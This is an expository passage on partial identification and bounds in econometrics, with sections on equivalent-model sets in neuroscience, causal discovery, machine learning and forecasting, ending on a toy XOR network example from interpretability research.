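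Even without such a rule, they found that large airlines and low-cost airlines such as Southwest affected their rivals' profits differently. An airline reduced its rivals' profits more if it served more of the routes from the airports concerned. They also predicted that repealing the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Dallas Love Field, would increase the number of markets served from that airport.

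Molinari notes that these limits give the sharp identified set for two firms whose decisions are not random, but only an outer set for larger games. Later methods can calculate the sharp set for any number of firms, but may need much more computation. In *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2021) extended the approach to the prices that airlines charge after entering, and used it to simulate how a merger between USAir and American would change prices and the choice of routes.

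### Restricting only the signs

Economists often know the direction of an effect but not its size. In the supply-and-demand example, we can assume that demand slopes down, supply slopes up, and the two shifts u and v are uncorrelated. Suppose the variance of u is 3 and the variance of v is 1, although the economist does not know this. Prices and quantities then both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If the demand slope is −b, the supply slope must be

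(1 + 0.5b)/(b + 0.5)

to make the shifts uncorrelated. As b rises from zero without limit, the supply slope falls from 2 towards 0.5. The supply slope therefore lies between 0.5 and 2, around its true value of 1, while the demand slope could be any negative number. Leamer derived bounds for this kind of model in 1981.

Macroeconomists similarly use **sign restrictions** to study the effects of shocks such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. Many different shocks move prices, output and interest rates at once, and researchers cannot tell from the data which shock caused which movement. Faust (1998), Canova and De Nicolo (2002) and Uhlig (2005) therefore restricted the direction of some responses and derived bounds on their size. For example, a researcher might keep every model in which a rise in interest rates does not raise prices, then report the range of effects on output. If the question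 is whether output rises or falls, the researcher should leave the sign of its response unrestricted, because otherwise the assumption would determine the answer.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Statisticians considered worst-case bounds long before Manski and did not find them very helpful. In their 1954 review of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a version for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly says that worst-case bounds on treatment effects often include zero, which makes them uninteresting in practice.

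Manski replies that researchers should accept wide bounds as a sign of how little they know. In the treatment example, an analyst who reports an effect of exactly 0.4 has used the same data as one who reports −0.3 to 0.7. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the two groups would do equally well, so it is doubtful if that assumption is. Manski calls the habit of hiding such doubts "incredible certitude". He also rejects the common practice of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, because he sees no serious reason to think that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

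This is a good argument for reporting the worst-case bounds, but not for stopping there. An effect of 0.7 would require that treatment would have succeeded for every untreated person, and that no treated person would have done well without it. Few analysts would believe this about a real treatment. The worst-case bounds therefore leave out some of what analysts know, and the method is often more useful with assumptions of moderate strength.

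Even wide bounds can guide a decision. In the treatment example, the success rate would be between 0.4 and 0.9 if everyone received treatment and between 0.2 and 0.7 if nobody did. Manski discusses several ways to choose:

- **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case. This favours treating everyone, because 0.4 is higher than 0.2.
- **Minimax regret** picks the option that could fall least far short of the best choice. Treating everyone could lower the success rate by up to 0.3, while treating nobody could forgo a gain of up to 0.7, so this also favours treating everyone.
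- If the government can treat only some people, minimax regret favours treating 70% of them. The loss is then at most 0.21, whether the treatment turns out to be harmful or helpful.

If treatment never harms and costs nothing, treating everyone is at least as good as any alternative, and the government needs none of these rules. But its decision then depends on that assumption rather than on the success rates. Manski concedes that without such an assumption, a decision rule can show that a choice is reasonable but not that it is the best one.

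The width of the bounds can also show which data would help. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) studies how to predict the outcomes of a new decision policy from records of an old one. The records contain no information about actions that the old policy never took. If such actions make up 10% of the new policy's decisions and outcomes range from 0 to 1, worst-case bounds on the new policy's average outcome are 0.1 wide. Trying those actions would narrow the bounds, while more records of the old policy would not.

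Extra data can add very little. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) examines whether asking people about their preferences helps to predict their choices. When answers reveal preferences only roughly, an answer tightens the worst-case bounds only if everyone who gave it made the same decision.

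## Attaching confidence statements to bounds

The survey bounds of 0.42 and 0.72 assumed that the researchers knew how the whole population would respond, but in practice they have only a sample. Suppose they contacted 1,000 people, of whom 420 said yes, 280 said no and 300 did not answer. The estimated bounds are still 0.42 and 0.72, but each now has sampling error.

The result therefore has two sources of uncertainty, sampling and missing responses. With 10,000 people and the same response rate, the sampling error in each bound would fall by about two thirds, but the gap of 0.3 between the bounds would remain. Molinari recommends reporting the estimated bounds with a confidence interval, so that readers can see how much of the interval's width comes from each source.

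### Covering the set or the true value

A 95% confidence interval for bounds can mean an interval that contains the whole identified set in 95% of samples, or one that contains the true value in 95% of samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that the true value is easier to cover, because any interval that contains the whole set also contains the true value.

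In the survey, the standard error is about 0.0156 for the lower end and 0.0142 for the upper end. To cover the whole set, the researchers extend each end outwards by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.389 to 0.748. Each extended end fails to reach the true end of the set in about 2.5% of samples, so the interval misses part of the set in about 5%.

To cover the true value, the interval needs to extend only 1.645 standard errors beyond each estimated bound, which gives 0.394 to 0.743. This is enough because the true value cannot be close to both ends at once. If it is 0.42, the interval will miss it only when the lower end is too high, which happens in 5% of samples. The upper end would have to be off by about 20 standard errors to exclude it.

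This argument fails when the identified set is very narrow. Suppose all 1,000 people answer and 600 say yes. The usual 95% interval, with a multiplier of 1.96, is 0.570 to 0.630. If one of the 600 had not answered, the bounds would be 0.599 and 0.600, and a multiplier of 1.645 would give an interval of 0.574 to 0.625. Losing an answer would make the interval narrower, which makes no sense. The true value is close to both ends of the identified set, so an error at either end could exclude it, and the interval would cover it only about 91% of the time.

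Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier C depend on the width of the set. It solves

Φ(C + w) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where w is the width divided by the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Width of the set, in standard errors | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 or more | about 1.65 |

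Researchers usually have to estimate the width too. Stoye (2007) noticed in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that Imbens and Manski had implicitly assumed this estimate becomes extremely precise as the width approaches zero. The assumption holds in the survey, where the width is the share of people who did not answer. It can fail if the two ends are estimated from separate groups of people, because the estimated width is then noisy even when the true width is zero. Stoye developed a confidence interval that does not need this assumption.

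Most later work aims to cover the true value, but Molinari gives two reasons to cover the whole set instead. First, a policymaker may want a decision that works for every value in the set. Second, some studies have no single true value. For example, when people report their beliefs about a future event as a range, such as 20% to 40%, the range itself may be what they believe.

Sometimes the same interval can serve as a confidence interval for both the whole set and the true value. In the treatment example, the two monotonicity assumptions together put the effect between 0 and 0.4. The assumptions fix the lower end at zero, so only the upper end has sampling error. With 500 treated and 500 untreated people, the standard error of the upper end is 0.028, and extending that end by 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from 0 to 0.447. This interval covers the whole set in 95% of samples and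 the true value in at least 95%. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) uses this kind of interval to study the effect of television debates.

### Keeping the values that a test does not reject

Many models do not give a formula for the two ends of a set. They give a list of conditions that the true parameters must satisfy, often in the form of **moment inequalities**, which say that some average in the population cannot exceed a limit. An analyst can build a confidence set from these in the same way as the Anderson-Rubin interval:

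1. Pick a candidate value for the parameters.
2. Calculate how far the data violate each condition, in standard errors. A condition that the data satisfy counts as zero.
3. Combine the violations, for example by taking the largest.
4. Keep the candidate if the result is below a threshold, then repeat for every other candidate.

In the airline example, the possibility "A much cheaper" requires airline A to fly at least 54% of routes alone, but the observed share was 50%. If the economist has data on 100 routes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the shortfall is 0.8 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 2,500 routes, the standard error is 1 percentage point, so the same shortfall is 4 standard errors and is unlikely to be chance.

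The threshold must be higher when a candidate has more conditions to meet. This candidate also predicts that A flies at most 72% of routes alone, that both airlines fly 4% of routes and that neither flies 9%. The last two predictions can each fail in two directions, so the candidate can fail by chance in six ways. A threshold of 2.4 standard errors keeps the total risk of wrongly rejecting it to about 5%. The economist would therefore keep "A much cheaper" with 100 routes and reject it with 2,500.

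Such a threshold is simple but often stricter than necessary, because a condition that holds by a wide margin will almost never fail by chance. The analyst could use a lower threshold if they knew how close each condition was to failing, but they can only estimate this from the sample. Much of the research on these methods deals with this problem.

Economists often want only one number from a model with many parameters. For example, *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) finds a confidence set for all the parameters, calculates how strongly demand responds to price for each value in the set, and reports the range. This is valid, but the range can be much wider than necessary. Molinari gives the example of a regression with ten parameters whose estimates are independent. The usual interval for one parameter extends 1.96 standard errors either way, while the range taken from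 a joint confidence set extends 4.28. A method similar to the profile likelihood gives a narrower range. It fixes the number of interest, chooses the other parameters to make the violations as small as possible, and tests the result.

### Priors that the data never update

Bayesian analysts start with a probability distribution, the **prior**, that describes their beliefs before they see the data. They then use the likelihood to update it to a **posterior**. In an identifiable model, the prior usually matters less as data accumulate. But the likelihood is the same for every value in an identified set, so the data cannot change the relative probabilities of those values.

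Poirier (1998) summed this up in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* by saying that there is no "Bayesian free lunch". An analyst can always get a posterior by starting from a proper prior, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. In the survey, the share m of non-respondents who would have said yes is one such quantity, provided that the analyst's prior for m does not depend on how the respondents answer. The table shows what three analysts would conclude about the population after unlimited data.

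| Prior for m | 95% posterior interval for the share saying yes | Probability that a majority would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.43 to 0.71 | 73% |
| Bell curve around 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.54 to 0.66 | over 99.9% |
| Bell curve around 0.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 63% |

All three posteriors are smooth and look like ordinary results, but they differ only because of their priors. All three intervals lie inside the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) showed in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, Bayesian intervals made up of the most probable values leave out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas confidence intervals extend beyond it. The difference can be large even when a model is almost identifiable. In one simulation in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for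 Identified Sets* (2016), 90% intervals taken from the percentiles of a posterior covered the identified set only about 66% of the time.

One solution is to draw conclusions about the set instead of the value inside it. Kline and Tamer (2016) start from a posterior for the quantities that the data determine and work out what it implies about the identified set. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, reach similar results by using many priors. They keep a single prior for the quantities that the data determine, which in the survey are the shares of people who say yes, say no or do not answer. For m they allow every possible prior, and they report what all the resulting posteriors have in common:

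- The **lower probability** of a claim is the smallest probability that any of the posteriors gives it, and the **upper probability** is the largest. With 1,000 people, the lower probability that more than 40% of the population would say yes is about 90%. For the claim that a majority would say yes, the lower probability is almost 0% and the upper is almost 100%, so the answer depends entirely on the prior for m.
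- The **set of posterior means** runs from about 0.42 to 0.72, and serves as an estimate of the identified set.
- The **robust credible region** has at least 95% probability under every one of the posteriors. Here it is about 0.389 to 0.748, the same as the confidence interval for the whole set.

Comparing the robust results with a standard Bayesian analysis shows how much the prior contributes. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to the effect of monetary policy on output. When they used sign restrictions alone, the standard results came largely from the prior. Adding assumptions that set some effects to zero made the prior less important. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) found that the standard and robust intervals for oil supply shocks were similar, because the restrictions left the prior little influence.

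Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) acknowledge that the class of priors is huge and may contain unrealistic ones. In the survey, the class includes complete certainty that every non-respondent would have said no. They propose a smaller class, which plays the same role as moderately strong assumptions do for worst-case bounds.

Policymakers face the same choice. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that a policy chosen with a single prior can depend on that prior no matter how much data there is. In one of its alternatives, the policymaker finds each policy's worst loss within the identified set for each plausible value of the quantities that the data determine. The policymaker then averages these losses over the posterior and picks the policy with the smallest average.

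### Empty and deceptively narrow sets

So far we have taken the assumptions to be true. If they are false, the identified set can be empty, as it was when one clinician's range of survival rates did not overlap with another's. The analyst can at least see from an empty set that something is wrong, but a slightly less serious error can produce a narrow set that looks like a precise result.

The three clinicians' ranges together gave a survival rate of 0.5 to 0.6. If the last range had started at 0.59 instead of 0.5, the result would have been 0.59 to 0.6. The ranges would then be close to contradicting one another, but the analyst might conclude from the narrow result that the data are very informative.

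Molinari describes a similar problem that Ponomareva and Tamer studied in 2011. It arises when researchers fit a straight line to data that give only a range for each outcome. Suppose the average outcome is between 0 and 2 when x is 0, between 1.9 and 3.9 when x is 1, and between 0 and 2 when x is 2. Although each range is 2 wide, a line can pass through all three only if its slope is between −0.1 and 0.1. The relationship probably rises and then falls, so the narrow range for the slope comes from wrongly assuming a straight line. If the middle range had started at 2.1, no line would have passed through all three.

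Sampling error can also push the estimated lower bound above the upper bound when the true bounds do not cross. A common test therefore rejects the model only if the confidence set is empty. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) derives a test of the model from the estimated interval. Molinari notes that more powerful tests exist and that confidence sets can be too small even when the model passes the test.

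Allowing for a limited amount of error in the assumptions does not always help. Suppose two instruments each give an estimate of the demand slope, and the analyst assumes that their squared errors sum to at most 4. If both estimates are −2, the slope can be anything from −3.4 to −0.6. If they are −1 and −3, the slope must be between −3 and −1, and if they are −0.6 and −3.4, it must be between −2.2 and −1.8. The range narrows as the instruments disagree more, because the disagreement uses up more of the allowed error.

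*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) finds this behaviour in a general class of models and proposes confidence intervals that widen as the disagreement grows. They are centred on the **pseudo-true value**, the parameter value that fits best when none fits exactly. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) uses a related idea to produce an interval even when the estimated bounds cross. An analyst who uses such an interval should still report when the bounds cross, since that is evidence against the assumptions.

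### How far an assumption can fail

In **breakdown analysis**, an analyst starts with a conclusion and works out how far an assumption can fail before the conclusion no longer follows. The method goes back to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995.

Suppose the survey researchers want to conclude that a majority would say yes. If non-respondents are like respondents, m is 0.6 and the population share is 0.60. The share falls to one half when 0.42 + 0.3m = 0.5, which gives a **breakdown point** of about m = 0.27. The conclusion holds unless non-respondents are at least 33 percentage points less likely than respondents to say yes.

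Although the data do not determine m, they do determine the breakdown point, so the researchers can calculate its uncertainty with ordinary methods. With 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.046. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives 0.34, so they can be 95% confident of a majority if at least 34% of non-respondents would have said yes.

Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, extended the method to several assumptions at once. In the treatment example, the effect was 0.4 if the treated and untreated groups would do equally well under the same conditions. Suppose instead that the treated group's success rate would be up to c higher than the untreated group's if neither group were treated, and up to d higher if both were. The smallest possible effect is then 0.4 − (c + d)/2. It is positive when c + d is below 0.8, so the line c + d = 0.8 is the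 **breakdown frontier**. If c is 0.2, for example, the effect must be positive for any d below 0.6.

A stronger conclusion has a lower frontier. Concluding that the effect is at least 0.2 requires c + d to be no more than 0.4. An effect of at least 0.5 does not follow even if both assumptions hold exactly. Relaxing them makes such an effect possible but cannot establish it, because smaller effects become possible too.

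Masten and Poirier applied the method to data from northern Uganda to study what share of people would earn higher wages later in life as a result of being a child soldier. To get a single answer, they had to assume that who became a soldier was as good as random, and that soldiering did not change anyone's rank in the wage distribution. Sufficiently weak conclusions held even when both assumptions failed. Some stronger conclusions held when ranks changed, but were more sensitive to whether becoming a soldier was random.

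Economists have recently applied breakdown frontiers to other methods, including one that estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes over time in places with and without it. This method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, and that nobody reacted before it began. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) calculates, for each amount of early reaction, how far the trends can differ before the data no longer show a positive effect.

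Studies of firms' efficiency often have to assume particular distributions for inefficiency and random noise to tell them apart. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) found that once the assumption about inefficiency was relaxed even slightly, the conclusion it examined held only if the assumption about noise was exactly or almost exactly right.

A frontier computed from outer bounds alone will be too conservative. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) points out that a conclusion may then hold under larger violations of the assumptions than the frontier indicates.

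A breakdown point does not measure how far an assumption actually fails, so the survey researchers still have to judge whether non-respondents could be 33 points less likely to say yes. They could get direct evidence by persuading a random sample of the 300 non-respondents to answer.

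## Reporting a set of models instead of one

A confidence set contains the values of a quantity that the data do not rule out. To explain how a system works, the analyst may need to list whole models instead, as Brown and colleagues did when they kept 704 parameter sets for the PC12 cell. Neuroscience, causal discovery, machine learning and economic forecasting each have an established way to do this.

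### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In lobsters and crabs, a small group of neurons controls the pylorus, a part of the stomach. The pacemaker neurons fire first, then a neuron called LP, then several called PY, in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated whether this rhythm requires precise settings of the neurons and their connections.

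They used a simplified circuit with one model neuron of each type and seven connections, or synapses. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths (conductances), from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the conductances of their ion channels. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths, or 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated all of them and applied increasingly strict requirements.

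| Requirement | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|
| The neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 (20%) |
| In addition, 15 features of the rhythm are within the normal range for lobsters | 452,516 (2.2%) |
| In addition, all 15 features are within 10% of those of one chosen circuit | 207 to 633, depending on the circuit |

The normal range covered two standard deviations either side of the average in recordings of 99 lobsters. A full cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

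All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the 452,516 circuits. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was above 3 nanosiemens, out of a possible 100, in only 0.1% of these circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Even in the smallest groups, whose rhythms were almost identical, most synapses covered the whole range.

The conductances cannot vary independently across these wide ranges. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* fitted a version of the model with 31 adjustable conductances to a recording from a crab. Many conductances had wide ranges, but when the researchers drew each one independently from its own range, the circuits rarely produced the rhythm. When they fixed all but two conductances at working values, the other two had to stay within narrow limits and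 often had to change together. The researchers also found a continuous path of working circuits between two very different ones, but steps off this path in the stiffest directions quickly destroyed the rhythm.

### Evidence from real animals

The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, but real animals might use only a few of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits was an adequate way to find out which ones they use.

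Goaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, measured the strengths of two of the circuit's synapses onto LP in 22 crabs. The standard deviations were 33% and 41% of the averages. The timing of the bursts varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 5% of a cycle. But crabs in which one of these synapses was stronger tended to have a later LP burst, with a correlation of 0.77.

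Circuits that vary this much may all still work well. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimization and variability can coexist* that performance is often sloppy near an optimum, so individual parameters can vary widely among animals whose circuits all work almost as well as possible.

Systems can also produce different outputs when some of their parts are the same. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* modelled neurons that drive the leech's heart. With synapses close to their measured strengths, one set of ion-channel conductances reproduced the different rhythms of six leeches. Other sets also worked, so it was impossible to tell from the rhythms alone whether the leeches' ion channels differed.

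Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that are not visible in its normal output. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which researchers removed the circuit from crabs and warmed it. Over a wide range of temperatures, the rhythm sped up but kept its relative timing, and different crabs' circuits responded alike. At higher temperatures, the rhythm broke down differently in each. In one example at 31°C, the pacemaker neurons fell silent while PY fired continuously, and the normal rhythm returned after cooling. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* (Stein, Torres and colleagues, 2023) reports similar variation in two more crab species. We would expect this variation if similar rhythms came from different conductances,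 although the breakdowns alone do not show which conductances differ.

A set of models can still support a general conclusion. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models with similar rhythms but very different conductances. They randomly changed either the synapses or the ion channels in each model, and repeated this 1,000 times for each size of change. The models differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in ion channels than in synapses.

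### Diagrams that imply the same independences

Researchers in causal discovery try to infer causes from observational data. They represent a possible explanation as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose X, Y and Z are the activity levels of three genes. Three of the possible diagrams are:

- the chain X→Y→Z
- its reversal X←Y←Z
- the fork X←Y→Z

In all three, X and Z are generally correlated, but become independent once we know Y. In the chain, for example, X affects Z only through Y, so if we know Y, learning X gives us no more information about Z.

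The diagrams also allow exactly the same probability distributions. The chain gives the probability of a particular combination as

P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Since P(x) × P(y | x) equals P(y) × P(x | y), we can rewrite this as P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y), which is the formula for the fork. Reversing the other arrow in the same way gives the reversed chain. Unless we assume something more about the form of the relationships, no amount of observational data can distinguish the three.

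In the **collider** X→Y←Z, X and Z start out independent and become dependent once we know Y, which is the opposite of the pattern in the other three diagrams. Suppose X and Z are each active half the time, independently, and Y is active whenever at least one of them is. Learning only whether Z is active doesn't change the probability that X is active. But if we know that Y is active, that probability rises to two thirds, and if we then learn that Z is inactive, it rises to one.

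Diagrams that imply the same independences form a **Markov equivalence class**. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two diagrams belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes are not directly connected.

Researchers can represent a class with a single graph, the **completed partially directed acyclic graph**, or CPDAG. It has an arrow wherever the direction is the same in every diagram in the class, and a plain line wherever the direction differs. The chain, its reversal and the fork become X—Y—Z, while the collider keeps both arrows because it is the only diagram in its class. We cannot choose the direction of each plain line separately, because pointing both lines at Y would produce the collider.

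A collider can also determine the direction of other arrows. If we add a fourth gene W that is connected only to Y in X→Y←Z, the new arrow must run from Y to W. The opposite direction would create new colliders at Y and make X and W independent, but they are correlated in the data.

A program can find the graph by starting with a line between every pair of variables and removing a line whenever a test finds the pair independent, either outright or given other variables. It then marks the colliders and adds any arrows that follow from them. The method assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, and that no two effects cancel in a way that makes connected variables look independent.

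### Listing the possible effects

*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) uses the equivalence class to estimate the effects of interventions. Its method, IDA, calculates the effect of one variable on another separately for each diagram in the class. For linear relationships, it uses a regression that adjusts for the direct causes of the variable we intend to change.

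Suppose each gene's activity has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlations are 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.4 between X and Z. The table shows how much raising X or Y by 1 changes Z.

| Diagram | Effect of raising X | Effect of raising Y |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| X←Y←Z | 0 | 0 |
| X←Y→Z | 0 | 0.5 |

IDA therefore reports the possible effects of X as 0.4, 0 and 0, and those of Y as 0.5, 0 and 0.5. An experiment that changes Y would distinguish all three diagrams, because the change would affect only Z in the chain, only X in the reversal and both in the fork.

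A class can contain too many diagrams to list, so Maathuis and colleagues also developed a faster version that looks only at the possible direct causes of the variable being changed. It finds the same distinct effects but doesn't count how many diagrams imply each one. They applied their approach to data on vitamin production in a bacterium, with 4,088 genes and only 71 samples.

The list may be wrong if the graph is wrong. With 100 samples, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.2 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the program will often miss a real but weak connection. The resulting class will then not contain the true diagram. The list could also omit the true effect if an unmeasured gene affects both Y and Z.

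### Models that predict almost equally well

In machine learning, the **Rashomon set** contains all models in a chosen class whose performance is within a stated tolerance of the best. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 and named it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Models in a Rashomon set need not be observationally equivalent. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, and further data may show that one is slightly better.

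A common way to find such models is to train repeatedly from different random starting points. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, did this with models that predict a car's actions from the positions and movements of surrounding objects. They kept every model whose performance was at least 95% of the best in its class. All 100 of their models based on decision trees passed, but only 32 of their 116 neural networks did. The models they kept differed considerably in which features mattered.

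In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) developed a way to measure this kind of disagreement. They shuffle one variable's values between cases, which removes the variable's information about the outcome, and divide the model's average error after shuffling by its average error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable. They then find the smallest and largest ratios across the Rashomon set.

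Suppose we predict students' final marks from two earlier tests. Both test scores have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The final mark equals the first score plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each model predicts the final mark as a weighted average of the two scores, and we measure its mean squared error. The best model gives all the weight to the first test.

| Tolerance above the lowest error | Weight on the first test | Reliance on the first test |
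|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 to 1 | 1.9 to 3 |
| 5% | 0.29 to 1 | 1.2 to 3 |
| 10% | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

With a tolerance of 10%, a good model can leave out either test but not both, and the separate ranges for the two tests do not show this restriction.

The result also depends on the class of models. If we allowed weights to be negative, as long as they all still added up to 1, a model with a weight of 2 on the first test and −1 on the second would also be within 10% of the best. The upper limit for reliance on the first test would then rise from 3 to about 8.

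Fisher and colleagues used their method to study how much a commercial score for predicting reoffending might depend on race and sex, without access to the company's formula.

### Enumerating every good decision tree

Retraining finds only some of the models in a Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program can find every model in the set when the models are small decision trees, which classify cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

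Their program scores each tree by adding a small penalty for each leaf, or final category, to the tree's error rate. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best tree has four leaves and an error rate of 20%, for a score of 0.24. With a tolerance of 5%, the program must find every tree that scores at most 0.252. If a partly built tree has at least four leaves, and its finished leaves already misclassify 22% of all cases, any completed version will score at least 0.26. The program can therefore discard all these versions without constructing them.

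Even in a complete list, the number of trees can overstate the number of different decision rules, because two trees that apply the same tests in a different order may classify every case identically.

### Removing forecasts that are significantly worse

Economists often compare several forecasts of the same quantity, such as inflation. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a method that keeps every model the data cannot distinguish from the best:

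1. Test whether all the remaining models have the same average error.
2. If the test finds a significant difference, remove the model with the strongest evidence against it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and report the models that remain.

At the 95% level, the final set will contain the best of the original models in at least about 95% of large samples.

Suppose models A, B and C forecast electricity demand for 100 days, with average squared errors of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.40. The standard error is 0.05 for the gap between A and B, and 0.1 for the gaps between C and the others. C is 4 standard errors worse than A, so we remove it. B is only 1 standard error worse than A, so we keep A and B.

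If the averages stayed the same over 1,600 days, the standard errors would be a quarter as large. B would then be 4 standard errors worse than A, and we would remove it too. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of 10% would still contain B, because B's error is only 5% higher. The Rashomon set is more useful when a 5% difference does not matter, and the model confidence set when the goal is to find the best forecast.

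With only ten days of data, C would be less than 1.3 standard errors worse than A, and all three models would stay in the set. A large model confidence set may therefore mean that the models are equally good or that the sample is too small. A small set doesn't show that its models are good, because all the original candidates might have been poor.

### Choices that shape the set

The table compares the four approaches.

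| Field | What admits a model | How researchers find the set | Usual summary | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Its output is within the range seen in animals | Simulate a grid or search for good fits | Example circuits and parameter ranges | Some circuits that pass may not occur in any animal |
| Causal discovery | It implies the independences found in the data | Statistical tests followed by logical rules | One graph, or a list of possible effects | A wrong test or unmeasured cause can exclude the true diagram |
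| Machine learning | Its error is close to the lowest | Retraining, optimisation or enumeration | The range of each variable's importance | The tolerance may be arbitrary, and retraining misses models |
| Forecasting | No remaining model is significantly better | Repeated testing and removal | The surviving models | Too little data leaves poor models in the set |

All four require a tolerance, but some tolerances are easier to justify than others. Prinz and colleagues based theirs on the variation between real lobsters, whereas a 5% limit on a model's error is often just a convention. In causal discovery, the tolerance is the significance level of the tests. A stricter level makes the program remove more lines, which produces a different class of diagrams that need not include any of the old ones, rather than simply a larger or smaller set.

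The **model class** limits what any search can find. Prinz and colleagues left two types of neuron out of their models. They suggested that some of the circuits that passed might fail if they also had to respond correctly to the chemicals that modulate them.

The **completeness of the search** matters most for claims about what all the models share. Two good models that differ on a feature prove that it is not universal, but finding the same feature in 100 models does not rule out an exception elsewhere. In a test on a single-neuron model, *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* found that a standard search algorithm returned good fits from only small parts of the range of parameter values that worked. Even a complete grid search has gaps. Prinz and colleagues, for example, tried only 16 model neurons and a few strengths for each synapse.

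Finally, the analyst has to decide whether to report individual models, the features they share, or parameter ranges. Individual models show how the parts work together, but 452,516 are too many to read through. Shared features are easier to use, although there may be few of them. Ranges are compact but hide how the parameters depend on one another.

An average can mislead because it may not describe any model in the set. IDA's three possible effects of X on Z average 0.13, but each diagram implies either 0.4 or 0. Averaging also treats the three diagrams as equally likely, which the data do not show. Similarly, the 2.2% of circuits that passed the lobster test is not the probability that a random circuit in nature would work, because the percentage depends on how many weak synapses the grid includes.

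## Evidence that one network behaviour has many circuit explanations

Economists and biologists must infer their models' parameters from data. Researchers who study a trained neural network already know every weight, and they can change any component and rerun the network as often as they like. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, people design a network's learning process but don't design what it learns.

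The shorter description that researchers want to replace the weights with is undetermined, because several different circuits can pass the same test.

### Two circuits in one network

We can see how this happens in a made-up network that is small enough to check by hand. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs a and b, it has four hidden neurons:

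- N₁ = a + b
- N₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
- N₃ = max(0, a − b)
- N₄ = max(0, b − a)

The output is ½N₁ − N₂ + ½N₃ + ½N₄, and we take the answer to be 1 if the output is above ¼.

| a, b | Output of the full network | With only N₁ and N₂ | With only N₃ and N₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

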